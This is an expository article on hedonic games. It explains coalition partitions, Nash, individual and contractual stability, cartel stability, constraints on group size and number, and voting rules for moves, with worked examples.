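# Stable partitions in hedonic games: when moves by single players reach them, and when they cannot

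## What is a hedonic game?

A hedonic game is a mathematical model of how players sort themselves into groups when each player cares only about who else is in its own group. The players may be people choosing housemates, countries forming alliances or nodes in a network. The outcome puts every player in exactly one group. The model is part of game theory, and both economists and computer scientists study it. The handbook chapter *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) lists applications that include research teams, coalition governments, clusters in social networks and task sharing among wireless devices.

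The word "hedonic" comes from the Greek for "pleasurable". In a hedonic game, a player's satisfaction depends only on who else is in its group, not on how the remaining players arrange themselves. This is a fair approximation for guests at a banquet, since few people mind who sits with whom three tables away. But it is a strong assumption for political parties, because members of a small party may care a great deal whether its two largest rivals merge, and a hedonic game cannot represent that concern.

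### Coalitions, partitions and preferences

The set of players is $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$. A *coalition* is any nonempty subset of $N$, including a single player. A *partition*, also known as a coalition structure, divides $N$ into disjoint coalitions, so that every player belongs to exactly one. We write $\pi(i)$ for the coalition in a partition $\pi$ that contains player $i$. In the *singleton partition* every player is alone, and the *grand coalition* contains all players.

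Each player ranks the coalitions it could belong to from best to worst, with ties allowed. Players compare partitions by their own coalition in each, so player $i$ prefers $\pi$ to $\pi'$ exactly when it prefers $\pi(i)$ to $\pi'(i)$.

Aziz and Savani illustrate this with a standard three-player game. Each player prefers being in a pair to being alone, and being alone to being in a group of three. Player 1 prefers pairing with 2 to pairing with 3, player 2 prefers 3 to 1, and player 3 prefers 1 to 2. So player 1 ranks its four possible coalitions in the order {1,2}, {1,3}, {1}, {1,2,3}. The game has five partitions. One puts all the players together, one leaves each player alone, and the other three each pair two players and leave the third alone. Player 1 is indifferent between the partitions {{1},{2},{3}} and {{1},{2,3}} because it is alone in both.

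Replacing the ranking with numbers is often convenient. A *utility* function $u_i$ gives each coalition $S$ containing player $i$ a number $u_i(S)$, with higher numbers for better coalitions. Player $i$'s utility for a whole partition is the utility of the player's own coalition, so $u_i(\pi) = u_i(\pi(i))$. *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (2024) uses the term "cardinal hedonic game" for a game with such numbers. A ranking shows whether a player gains from a change, but utilities also show how much, which is needed for any argument that adds up gains and losses across players.

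In a *move*, one player leaves its coalition and either joins another coalition in the partition or goes off alone, while everyone else stays put. It is an *improving move* if that player ends up strictly better off. Suppose the current partition in the three-player game is {1,3},{2}. Player 1 can make an improving move by leaving 3 to join 2, its favorite partner. This leaves player 3 alone, without its own favorite partner. A move can change the utility of the other players in the coalitions that the player leaves and joins, but these changes don't affect whether the move is improving.

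### Where the model came from

Drèze and Greenberg (1980) introduced the idea in *Hedonic Coalitions* as part of a larger economic model, in which a player's utility depended on the goods it consumed and the coalition it belonged to. They showed that goods may have to pass from one coalition to another before the economy reaches a Pareto optimum, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. They also asked under what conditions no individual has both the incentive and the opportunity to change coalitions, and later work on single-player moves took up this question.

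Two decades later, three papers gave the subject its modern form, which drops the goods and has players care only about who is in their coalition. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, studied the core of such games, which consists of the partitions that no group of players would jointly abandon to form a new coalition that each of them prefers. Cechlárová and Romero-Medina (2001), in *Stability in coalition formation games*, started from players' rankings of other individuals and extended them to groups by two rules, judging a group by its best member or by its worst. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, focused on moves by single players, and the restricted classes of games they analyzed are still the usual test cases.

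The model also covers older problems such as matching, in which people pair off. Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022) point out in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* that matching is coalition formation with only coalitions of size two allowed.

### How many partitions there are

With three players, anyone can write out the five partitions and inspect them. This soon stops being possible. Mathematicians call the number of partitions of $n$ players the Bell number $B_n$, and a short argument shows how to compute it. Take one more player, number $n+1$, and suppose that exactly $k$ of the other $n$ players are outside its coalition. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose those $k$ outsiders and $B_k$ ways to divide them up among themselves. Adding over all possible $k$ gives

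$$B_{n+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} B_k, \qquad B_0 = 1.$$

For four players the sum is $1 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 15$. The table lists these numbers beside the number of coalitions that each player has to rank, which is $2^{n-1}$ because each of the other $n-1$ players is either in the coalition or out of it.

| Players | Coalitions each player ranks | Partitions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 |
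| 5 | 16 | 52 |
| 6 | 32 | 203 |
| 10 | 512 | 115,975 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1,382,958,545 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 51,724,158,235,372 |

A computer that checked a billion partitions a second would need more than 14 hours to check every partition of 20 players and about 147 years for 25 players.

Looking at moves by single players avoids having to search the full list of partitions. Felipe, Avrachenkov and Menasché (2025), in *From Leiden to Pleasure Island*, represent each partition as a point and draw a line between two points when one player's move leads from one partition to the other. In a partition with $k$ coalitions, a player can join one of $k-1$ others or go off alone, so each player has at most $k$ moves. Together, the $n$ players never have more than $n(n-1)$ moves. With ten players, that is at most 90 moves from any partition, compared with 115,975 partitions in total. This makes it easy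 to check whether anyone wants to move from a given partition, even when there are too many partitions to search. Whether a series of improving moves ever reaches a partition that no player wants to leave depends on the players' preferences.

### Games that a few numbers describe

The preferences are also too large to write down. In a game with twenty players, each player ranks 524,288 coalitions, so the full set of rankings has more than ten million entries. Most research therefore concerns classes of games in which a short description generates the whole ranking.

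In an *additively separable game*, player $i$ gives every other player $j$ a value $v_i(j)$, which may be negative, and its utility is the sum over its companions:

$$u_i(S) = \sum_{j \in S,\; j \neq i} v_i(j).$$

A player on its own has utility 0. Describing a game with twenty players now takes only 380 numbers. A directed graph can represent them, where the arrow from $i$ to $j$ has weight $v_i(j)$.

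This representation is compact, but it requires that a companion's value never depend on who else is present. The three-player game above violates this requirement. Player 1 prefers a pair with either of the others to being alone, so $v_1(2)$ and $v_1(3)$ would both have to be positive. But it also prefers being alone to being with both, so their sum would have to be negative. No values satisfy both conditions, so a game can fall outside the class when a player likes company but dislikes crowds.

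An additively separable game is *symmetric* if any two players give each other the same value, $v_i(j) = v_j(i)$. An undirected graph with one weight on each link then describes the whole game, so 190 numbers are enough for twenty players. Two members of the same coalition can still have very different utilities, because they may value the other members differently.

A *fractional game* uses the average in place of the sum:

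$$u_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} v_i(j), \qquad v_i(i) = 0.$$

The player counts itself as a member worth 0, so the divisor is the full size of the coalition. When every value is 0 or 1, the average is the share of the coalition that the player counts as friends. A variant, the modified fractional game, divides by $|S|-1$ instead (Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2026, *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*).

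Replacing a sum with an average can reverse what players want. In *Fractional Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2017) give an example with six players in two triangles of mutual friends, where each player also has one friend in the other triangle. If utilities are sums, each player gets 2 from its own triangle and 3 from the grand coalition, so everyone wants to merge. If utilities are averages, these values become 2/3 and 1/2, so everyone wants to stay apart. Aziz and colleagues compare this with the dispute in population ethics over whether to judge a world by its total or average well-being. Under averaging, a newcomer whom a player likes can make the coalition worse for that player. If a player values its two companions at 6 each, its utility is 12/3 = 4, and adding a third companion it values at 1 lowers its utility to 13/4 = 3.25.

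In an *anonymous game*, a player's preferences depend only on the size of its coalition, not on who else is in it. Each player $i$ has a ranking $\succsim_i$ of the sizes $1, \dots, n$, and it likes coalition $S$ at least as much as $T$ exactly when $|S| \succsim_i |T|$. For example, a player may want to dine at a table of four, whoever the other three are.

*Diversity games* divide the players into types, and a player cares only about the share of each type in its coalition. With two types, red and blue, a single fraction is enough. If $R$ is the set of red players, the red share of a coalition is

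$$\theta(S) = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S|},$$

and each player ranks the possible values of $\theta$. A coalition of two red players and one blue is then exactly as good as a coalition of four red and two blue. Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi (2019), who defined the class in *Hedonic Diversity Games*, describe a conference dinner attended by junior and senior researchers. Some juniors want to relax among other juniors, while others hope to meet senior people, and the seniors differ in the same way. The model can hold all these tastes at once, because nothing in it requires players to prefer their own type.

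### A game with four players

The following game is small enough to work out by hand. Its players are the nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3 of a network. Nodes 0, 1 and 2 form a triangle, and node 3 is linked only to node 0.

Felipe and colleagues treat the constant Potts model, a score for dividing networks into communities, as a hedonic game. Two linked nodes are worth $1-\gamma$ to each other, and two unlinked nodes are worth $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The game is additively separable, and it is symmetric because the two nodes in each pair value each other equally.

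The utilities take a simple form. If node $i$ has $d$ links to other members of coalition $S$, then it has no link to the remaining $|S|-1-d$ members, and

$$u_i(S) = (1-\gamma)\,d - \gamma\,(|S|-1-d) = d - \gamma\,(|S|-1).$$

A node thus gains 1 for each of its links inside its coalition and loses $\gamma$ for each companion, linked or not. At $\gamma = 0$, no node can do better than in the grand coalition. Aziz and colleagues note that, more generally, an additively separable game without negative values leads to the grand coalition, which gives no information about the structure of the network. At $\gamma = 1$, a link is worth 0 and a missing link is worth −1, so no coalition is better than being alone. For values in between, a node gains $1 - \gamma$ from each linked companion and loses $\gamma$ from each unlinked one.

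Now let $\gamma = 0.1$, so that a linked companion is worth 0.9 and an unlinked one −0.1. The table compares the grand coalition with the partition {0,1,2},{3}, which keeps the triangle together and leaves node 3 alone.

| Node | Utility in {0,1,2},{3} | At γ = 0.1 | Utility in the grand coalition | At γ = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 − 2γ | 1.8 | 3 − 3γ | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2 − 2γ | 1.8 | 2 − 3γ | 1.7 |
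| 2 | 2 − 2γ | 1.8 | 2 − 3γ | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 3γ | 0.7 |

In the grand coalition, node 3 has one linked companion and two unlinked ones, which gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. Node 1 has two linked companions and one unlinked, which gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

The two partitions are one move apart. If node 3 joins the triangle, its utility rises from 0 to 0.7, so this is an improving move. Node 0 gains 0.9, while nodes 1 and 2, which have no link to node 3, lose 0.1 each.

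## When is a partition stable from inside and from outside?

Felipe and colleagues call a coalition *internally stable* if no member would gain by moving alone to another existing coalition, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining it alone. They call a partition stable when every coalition in it meets both conditions.

Both conditions rest on the same comparison. Let $B$ be player $i$'s coalition and $A$ another coalition in the partition. Player $i$ wants to move from $B$ to $A$ when

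$$u_i(A \cup \{i\}) > u_i(B).$$

Coalition $B$ is internally stable if this inequality fails for every member $i$ of $B$ and every other coalition $A$. Coalition $A$ is externally stable if the inequality fails for every player $i$ outside $A$, where $B$ is that player's own coalition.

A coalition can meet one condition but not the other. In the partition {0,1,2},{3} of the four-node network at $\gamma = 0.1$, node 3 would gain 0.7 by joining the triangle, while no member of the triangle would gain by joining node 3. The triangle is therefore internally but not externally stable, and {3} is externally but not internally stable.

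### One move breaks both conditions

In that example, a single improving move causes both failures. The same is true of every partition, so the two conditions are equivalent when we require them of all coalitions.

Every coalition in a partition is internally stable exactly when every coalition is externally stable. If a player $i$ wants to leave its coalition $B$ for another coalition $A$, then $B$ is not internally stable and $A$ is not externally stable. Any move that violates one condition therefore violates the other, so checking both means going through the same list of moves twice, once by origin and once by destination. The proof makes no assumption about preferences, so it holds in every hedonic game.

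The exception is a player who leaves to be alone. The external condition can't cover this case, because the player moves to the empty set and there is no coalition whose external stability could fail. We can extend the internal condition to cover it by requiring that no member wants to join another coalition or to be alone.

A partition is *Nash stable* if no player has an improving move of either kind. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) covers both kinds by letting a player move to another "(possibly empty)" coalition. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, which here is the choice of coalition. By the argument above, a partition is Nash stable exactly when every coalition is externally stable and every player does at least as well as it would alone. Game theorists call the second condition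 *individual rationality*.

Nash stability is hard to satisfy because a player can move without anyone's permission. Rules that require consent block some moves, so more partitions are stable. The three-player game introduced earlier, in which everyone likes pairs and dislikes the group of three, has no Nash stable partition. Anyone would leave the group of three to be alone, and if all three were alone, any of them would join another. In each of the three partitions with a pair, one member of the pair prefers the player left out and would move to join them.

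### The stable partitions of the four-node network

In the four-node network, a node with $d$ links inside its coalition $S$ has utility $d - \gamma(|S|-1)$. The value of $\gamma$ determines which of the 15 partitions are Nash stable, and we can find them by considering each coalition node 3 could be in. We first assume $\gamma < 1$.

If node 3 is alone, the other three nodes must form the triangle, since otherwise one of them would gain by joining another. If node 3 shares a coalition with others but not with node 0, it has no links there and gains by moving to node 0's coalition. If nodes 0 and 3 form a pair, node 0 gains by joining nodes 1 and 2 if those two are together, and if they are apart, one of them gains by joining the other.

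The partition {0,1,3},{2} is also unstable. Node 1 has utility $1-2\gamma$ there and would get $1-\gamma$ with node 2, so it gains by moving whenever $\gamma$ is positive. At $\gamma = 0$, node 2 gains by joining the other three. The same reasoning rules out {0,2,3},{1}.

That leaves the grand coalition and {0,1,2},{3}, and which of them is stable depends on node 3. It gets $1-3\gamma$ in the grand coalition and 0 alone, so it prefers the grand coalition when $\gamma < 1/3$ and being alone when $\gamma > 1/3$. In either partition, if node 3 does not gain by moving, no other node does. These results match the ranges that Felipe and colleagues list.

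| Value of γ | Nash stable partitions |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ γ < 1/3 | the grand coalition |
| γ = 1/3 | the grand coalition and {0,1,2},{3} |
| 1/3 < γ < 1 | {0,1,2},{3} |
| γ = 1 | the seven partitions whose coalitions contain no unlinked pair |

At $\gamma = 1$, where links add nothing to utility, any node that shares a coalition with a node it isn't linked to would rather be alone. In the seven partitions where no node is in this position, every node has utility 0 and cannot raise it by moving.

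Each partition in the table is stable over one unbroken range of $\gamma$, or at a single value. Felipe and colleagues prove that this is always so in their model. The gain from any move is linear in $\gamma$, so if it is not positive at two values of $\gamma$, it is not positive anywhere between them.

### When players cannot go off alone

Felipe and colleagues usually fix the number of communities at $K$ and allow some of them to be empty. A node can then leave to be on its own only if one of the $K$ communities is empty. With $K = 2$, a member of the grand coalition can move to the empty second community, but once both communities have members, no node can form a third.

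When $K = 1$, the grand coalition is internally stable because no other coalition exists, and externally stable because there are no outsiders. This holds whatever the players' utilities are. At $\gamma = 0.5$, node 3 has utility $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ in the grand coalition and would have 0 alone, so the grand coalition is not Nash stable in the usual sense, which allows a player to leave and be alone.

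A minimum group size can make a partition stable even though every player would be better off alone. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all players value each other at −1 and every coalition must have at least two members. If the players are divided into pairs, each has utility −1. A player would have utility 0 alone, but the rules forbid that, and joining another pair would lower the player's utility to −2. Nobody therefore wants to make any move that the rules allow.

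Whether such a partition should count as stable depends on the application. If a teacher assigns every student to a project group, a student can't choose to work alone, so the restricted definition fits. If people can stay at home, the restricted definition leaves out a move they would make.

### Older meanings of the same words

Economists used the terms "internal stability" and "external stability" for cartels long before their use for network communities. In the model of d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, $n$ identical firms sell the same product. A cartel of $k$ firms sets the price, and each firm outside takes that price as given and chooses how much to produce. Let $c(k)$ be the profit of a cartel member and $f(k)$ the profit of an outside firm. The cartel is internally stable if

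$$f(k-1) \le c(k),$$

so that no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if

$$c(k+1) \le f(k),$$

so that no outsider gains by joining.

This is not a hedonic game, because an outsider's profit depends on the size of a cartel to which it does not belong. The internal and external conditions are also not equivalent, because there is only one coalition and a firm that leaves it does not join another. For a cartel of size $k$, the internal condition concerns a move to size $k-1$ and the external condition a move to size $k+1$. Ties aside, though, a cartel of $k$ firms is internally stable exactly when a cartel of $k-1$ firms is not externally stable.

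d'Aspremont and colleagues give a numerical example in which demand at price $p$ is $n(1-p)$ and producing $q$ units costs $q^2/2$. With ten firms, the profits are as follows.

| Cartel size | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.1263 | 0.1275 |
| 3 | 0.1279 | 0.1308 |
| 4 | 0.1302 | 0.1356 |

A cartel of three is stable. A member's profit would fall from 0.1279 to 0.1275 if it left, and an outsider's would fall from 0.1308 to 0.1302 if it joined. Outsiders earn more than members, but a member can't get the outsiders' current profit by leaving, because its departure lowers the price. d'Aspremont and colleagues report that three is the only stable size in this example whenever there are at least four firms.

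They also prove that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. A single firm does better as a one-firm cartel than under full competition, so a cartel of one is internally stable. If an outsider would gain by joining, it joins. The larger cartel is also internally stable, because the newcomer would lose by leaving and, since all the firms are identical, so would every other member. Firms keep joining until no outsider would gain by it or no outsiders are left.

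John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used "internally stable" and "externally stable" in another sense, to describe a *set* of outcomes. *Internal Closedness and von Neumann-Morgenstern Stability in Matching Theory* (Faenza, Stein and Wan, 2022) applies this definition to matchings. One matching blocks another if it contains a pair who both prefer each other to their partners in the other matching. A set of matchings is internally stable if no matching in the set blocks another in the set, and externally stable if every matching outside the set is blocked by one inside.

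A matching in such a set need not be stable by itself. Faenza and colleagues give an example with eight people, 1 to 4 on one side and A to D on the other. The only set that meets both conditions contains two matchings: 1A, 2B, 3C, 4D and 1B, 2A, 3D, 4C. In the second matching, 3 and A prefer each other to their partners. The set still qualifies because the pair 3A occurs in neither of its matchings. By contrast, a partition is Nash stable only if no single player has an improving move, regardless of which partition the move would produce.

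### Limits on the number of groups

A limit on the number of groups can leave a game with no stable partition. *Stability and Segregation in Group Formation* (Milchtaich and Winter, 2001) studies people who want to be with others like themselves. Each person is a point and wants to minimize the average distance to the other members of their group. A person alone has distance 0, so without a limit the singleton partition is stable. The paper therefore limits the number of groups, as when there are only so many neighborhoods.

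The counterexample has two groups and five people, at the points (0, 0), (0, 47), (55, 62), (101, 55) and (74, −34). A sequence of improving moves can lead back to the partition it started from.

| Partition | Who moves | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| {1,2},{3,4,5} | 3 | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| {1,2,3},{4,5} | 4 | 93.0 | 87.6 |
| {1,2,3,4},{5} | 1 | 81.6 | 81.4 |
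| {2,3,4},{1,5} | 2 | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| {1,2,5},{3,4} | 5 | 95.6 | 95.4 |

After the fifth move the partition is {1,2},{3,4,5} again. Milchtaich and Winter report that the other ten ways of forming two groups are unstable too.

Distance is symmetric, so this example shows that symmetry between players does not guarantee a stable partition. If people cared about the total distance to their companions rather than the average, {1,2,3},{4,5} would be stable. Under averaging, person 4 leaves {4,5} to join {1,2,3}, but that move would raise person 4's total distance from 93.0 to 262.9.

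When the points lie on a line, a stable partition always exists. For two groups, Milchtaich and Winter credit the following argument to the economist Thomas Schelling. A cut divides the line into two groups. If one of the two people next to the cut prefers the other group, the cut moves past that person. After finitely many moves, both people next to the cut are content with their groups, and then so is everyone else.

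Other stable partitions on a line can have groups whose ranges overlap. In Milchtaich and Winter's example, one group has people at 0, 5, 5 and 5, and the other has people at 4, 4, 4 and 9. Nobody wants to switch, although all eight would be closer on average to the others in their group if the people at 4 swapped groups with the people at 5.

### Limits on the size of groups

Bullinger and colleagues study additively separable games in which every coalition must have at least $\lambda$ and at most $\mu$ members. Such limits can rule out every partition, whatever the players' preferences. For example, eight players can't form groups of five to seven. A valid partition of $n$ players exists exactly when $n \le \lfloor n/\lambda \rfloor\,\mu$, where $\lfloor n/\lambda \rfloor$ is the largest number of groups that can all reach the minimum size.

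A player may join a coalition only if the resulting coalition has a valid size. If players are also forbidden to leave behind a coalition that is too small, every symmetric game with a valid partition has a stable one. Bullinger and colleagues use an argument closely related to potential functions to show that the valid partition with the highest total utility is stable.

This guarantee disappears if players may leave too few behind. Suppose coalitions must have two or three members, and there are four players, one of whom is the center. The center and each other player value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. Every valid partition consists of two pairs. Either player in the pair without the center gains 1 by joining the other pair, which leaves a single player behind. This move harms nobody, so no valid partition is stable. Bullinger and colleagues state this result for all limits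 with $2 \le \lambda < \mu$, but their construction, which uses $2\lambda$ players, works only when $\mu < 2\lambda$. Otherwise, all the players fit into one coalition, which nobody can leave.

Without symmetry, a stable partition may not exist, even when players must leave a valid group behind. In one example, five players are in a circle, each assigns value 1 to the next player and 0 to the others, and groups must again have two or three members. Every valid partition then has a pair and a group of three. Some member of the group of three comes just before a member of the pair in the circle. That player has utility 0 and gains 1 by joining the pair, which turns the pair into a group of three and leaves a pair behind. Without the size limits, the grand coalition would be stable, because every player would be with the one player they value.

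Deciding whether a particular game has a stable partition is also hard. Bullinger and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete for additively separable games with any fixed maximum group size of at least two and no minimum. NP-complete problems are as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The question is also NP-complete without size limits. For games where the minimum is at least two and players may leave a group even if it then falls below the minimum, Bullinger and colleagues prove the question hard for every maximum larger than the minimum, except when groups must have two or three players. They leave that case open.

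## What changes when other players must consent to a move?

Many groups don't let people come and go as freely as Nash stability assumes. A club can turn an applicant away, and an army doesn't let its soldiers resign whenever they like. Game theorists model such rules by letting players block another player's improving move if it would harm them.

Suppose player $i$ would gain by moving from coalition $B$ to coalition $A$, where $A$ may be empty. The members of $A$ all accept the newcomer if

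$$u_j(A \cup \{i\}) \ge u_j(A) \quad \text{for every } j \in A,$$

and the companions in $B$ all let $i$ go if

$$u_j(B \setminus \{i\}) \ge u_j(B) \quad \text{for every } j \in B \setminus \{i\}.$$

A partition is *individually stable* if no improving move meets the entry condition, and *contractually Nash stable* if no improving move meets the exit condition. It is *contractually individually stable* if no improving move meets both. Bogomolnaia and Jackson introduced individual and contractual individual stability, and *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) added contractual Nash stability.

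Under all these definitions, players who are indifferent to a move consent to it. A player who leaves to be alone needs no permission to enter, and a player who is already alone needs no permission to leave.

Each veto can only rule out moves. Nash stability therefore implies the other three notions, and individual stability and contractual Nash stability each imply contractual individual stability, as *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) notes. A single three-player game is enough to show that none of these implications holds in reverse.

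### The undesired guest

In the "undesired guest" game, players 1 and 2 like each other and dislike player 3, who wants to be with both of them. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

| Player | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2} | {1} | {1,2,3} | {1,3} |
| 2 | {1,2} | {2} | {1,2,3} | {2,3} |
| 3 | {1,2,3} | {2,3} | {1,3} | {3} |

The game is additively separable, because we get these rankings if players 1 and 2 value each other at 1 and player 3 at −2, while player 3 values player 1 at 1 and player 2 at 2.

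In the partition {1,2},{3}, player 3 would gain 3 by joining the pair, so the partition is not Nash stable. But players 1 and 2 would each drop from 1 to −1, and either of them can veto the move if entry requires consent. Neither wants to leave the other, so the partition is individually stable.

The table shows how all five partitions fare.

| Partition | Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Nash | Individual | Contractual Nash | Contractual individual |
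|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1},{2},{3} | 0, 0, 0 | no | no | no | no |
| {1,2},{3} | 1, 1, 0 | no | yes | no | yes |
| {1,3},{2} | −2, 0, 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| {1},{2,3} | 0, −2, 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| {1,2,3} | −1, −1, 3 | no | no | yes | yes |

In the grand coalition, players 1 and 2 would each rather be alone. Either can leave under individual stability, but neither can under contractual Nash stability, because the other would be left alone with player 3, and player 3 would lose a companion. Player 3 likewise vetoes player 2's departure from {2,3}.

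The partition {1,3},{2} is stable only when both the coalition a player leaves and the coalition it joins can veto the move. Player 1 wants to leave, but player 3 would block this. Player 3 wants to join player 2, and player 1 would welcome that move, but player 2 would block it. If only one of the two coalitions had a veto, either player 1 or player 3 could move.

No partition in this game is Nash stable. This can happen with only two players, if one wants company and the other wants to be alone.

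### Players who cannot leave

In an individually stable partition, every player does at least as well as it would alone, because nobody can stop a player from going off alone. This is no longer guaranteed when members of a player's coalition can veto its departure. *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games* (2019) points out that contractual individual stability does not normally imply individual rationality, and players 1 and 2 in the grand coalition above are an example.

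Sung and Dimitrov discuss a more extreme case with five players in a circle. Each player values the player before it at 2, the player after it at 1, and the other two at −4. In the grand coalition every player has utility 2 + 1 − 4 − 4 = −5, and all five would rather be alone. Yet the grand coalition is contractually Nash stable, because if any player tried to leave, its two neighbors would object.

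The same idea gives a general construction for additively separable games in which every player who likes somebody is also liked by somebody. All the players whom somebody likes form one coalition, and everyone else stays alone. Each member of the large coalition is liked by another member, who would veto its departure. The players outside like nobody, so they have no reason to join. Sung and Dimitrov prove that this partition is contractually Nash stable, and their proof covers a somewhat wider class of games. But the construction does not depend on how much the members dislike one another, so the stability can come entirely from the vetoes.

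*Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games* identifies a class of games in which this can't happen. In a friend-oriented game with $n$ players, each player values a friend at $n$ and anyone else at −1. A player with even one friend in its coalition has positive utility, because the coalition contains at most $n-2$ players who aren't its friends. A player who would rather be alone must therefore have no friends there. If the game is symmetric, nobody in the coalition counts that player as a friend either, so the other members all prefer that it leave.

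### Which kinds of stability are always possible

Every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable partition. Coralio Ballester proved this in 2004, as *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) notes. One way to see this is to consider a Pareto-optimal partition, which every game with finitely many players has. A move that passes both vetoes would make the mover better off and nobody worse off, so no such move is possible from that partition. Whether a series of permitted moves ends in a stable partition is a separate question.

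A veto on one side alone gives no such guarantee. In the three-player game that Aziz and Savani use, where everyone likes pairs and dislikes the group of three, no partition is individually stable. From {1,2},{3}, for example, player 2 leaves to join player 3, who accepts because a pair is better than being alone. A veto on leaving helps in this game, since player 1 would use it to keep player 2. All three partitions with a pair are therefore contractually Nash stable.

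Sung and Dimitrov give a four-player game that has no stable partition even when players can veto a member's departure from their coalition. Players 1, 2 and 3 each value player 4 at 1. Player 1 values player 3 at −2, player 2 values player 1 at −2, and player 3 values player 2 at −2. All other values are 0.

Nobody places a positive value on player 1, 2 or 3, so nobody objects when one of them leaves a coalition. If any two of them share a coalition, one dislikes the other enough to want to leave. If they are in three different coalitions, at least one of them can join player 4 without also joining the player it dislikes. Some player can therefore always move, so no partition is contractually Nash stable.

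### Votes instead of vetoes

A veto lets one slightly unhappy member overrule everyone else. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) describes a general system in which the members vote on a move, with vetoes as a special case.

For a coalition $C$ and a player $i$, let $F_{\text{in}}(C,i)$ be the set of other members of $C$ who are strictly better off with $i$ in the coalition, and let $F_{\text{out}}(C,i)$ be the set of those who are strictly better off without $i$. Indifferent members are in neither set, so they have no vote. The rule has two quotas between 0 and 1, $q_{\text{out}}$ for leaving and $q_{\text{in}}$ for entering. An improving move from $B$ to $A$ goes ahead if

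$$|F_{\text{out}}(B,i)| \ge q_{\text{out}}\,\bigl(|F_{\text{in}}(B,i)| + |F_{\text{out}}(B,i)|\bigr)$$

and

$$|F_{\text{in}}(A,i)| \ge q_{\text{in}}\,\bigl(|F_{\text{in}}(A,i)| + |F_{\text{out}}(A,i)|\bigr).$$

With a quota of 0, the condition always holds, so the vote has no effect. With an entry quota of 1, the second condition reduces to $|F_{\text{out}}(A,i)| = 0$, meaning that nobody in $A$ objects. An exit quota of 1 likewise requires that nobody in $B$ objects. The four notions above are therefore the four cases in which each quota is either 0 or 1.

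| Exit quota | Entry quota | Resulting notion |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nash stability |
| 0 | 1 | individual stability |
| 1 | 0 | contractual Nash stability |
| 1 | 1 | contractual individual stability |

Raising either quota can block moves but cannot allow new ones, so a stable partition stays stable. Zech and Bullinger note that contractual individual stability is the only voting-based stability notion in the literature that guarantees a stable partition in every game.

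A quota of 1/2 gives majority voting, with ties in favor of the mover. *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe, 2023) studies majority votes in the joined coalition, in the abandoned coalition, in each of the two separately, and in a joint vote that pools the members of both. Suppose a player wants to leave one companion, who objects, for a group of three, who all approve. The move fails if it requires a majority in each coalition, because the companion is the only voter in the abandoned one, but it passes a joint vote by three to one.

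A partition is *popular* if no other partition would beat it in a vote among all the players. A popular partition allows no move that passes a joint vote. When a move passes, at least as many of the other affected players favor it as oppose it, and the mover's own vote breaks any tie. Everyone else is indifferent, so the new partition would beat the old one.

### Adding up likes and dislikes

*Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015) also considers rules that depend on how strongly the members feel. Under the *sum-in* rule, a player may join a coalition if its members' values for that player add up to at least 0. Under the *sum-out* rule, a player may leave a coalition if the other members' values for that player add up to at most 0.

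One example comparing the rules has six players, $a$ to $f$, in the partition {a,b,d},{c,e,f}. Player $c$ has utility −1 and wants to be alone. Player $f$ values $c$ at 1 and would veto the departure, but player $e$ values $c$ at −2 and would approve it. The vote is therefore tied, and $c$ can leave under any exit quota up to 1/2. It can also leave under the sum-out rule, because the sum of those two values, 1 − 2, is negative.

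Player $e$ wants to join $a$, $b$ and $d$. Two of them are in favor and one is against, so $e$ can enter under any quota up to 2/3, but not if each member has a veto. The partition is contractually individually stable because any improving move would be vetoed by someone in the coalition the player leaves or the one the player joins. If $c$ leaves to be alone, the resulting partition is individually stable. If $e$ and $f$ then end up with $a$, $b$ and $d$, the partition is Nash stable.

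In a symmetric game, the values that a coalition's members give a player add up to that player's own utility there. The sum-in rule therefore blocks a move only if the mover would have negative utility in the new coalition. If such a move is still an improvement, the player would gain even more by going off alone, which the rule allows. So the rule doesn't change which partitions are stable, and Gairing and Savani observe that it is essentially equivalent to having no restriction on entry.

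The sum-out rule does make a difference, because it stops every player whose current utility is positive from moving. Suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 1 to each other, players 1 and 3 are worth 5, and players 2 and 3 are worth −6. In the partition {1,2},{3}, player 1 would gain 4 by joining player 3. The sum-out rule forbids this because player 2 places a positive value on player 1. Nobody else wants to move, so the partition is stable, although the forbidden move would raise total utility from 2 to 10.

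Both sum rules need utilities on a common scale, whereas for a vote it is enough to know whether each member gains or loses.

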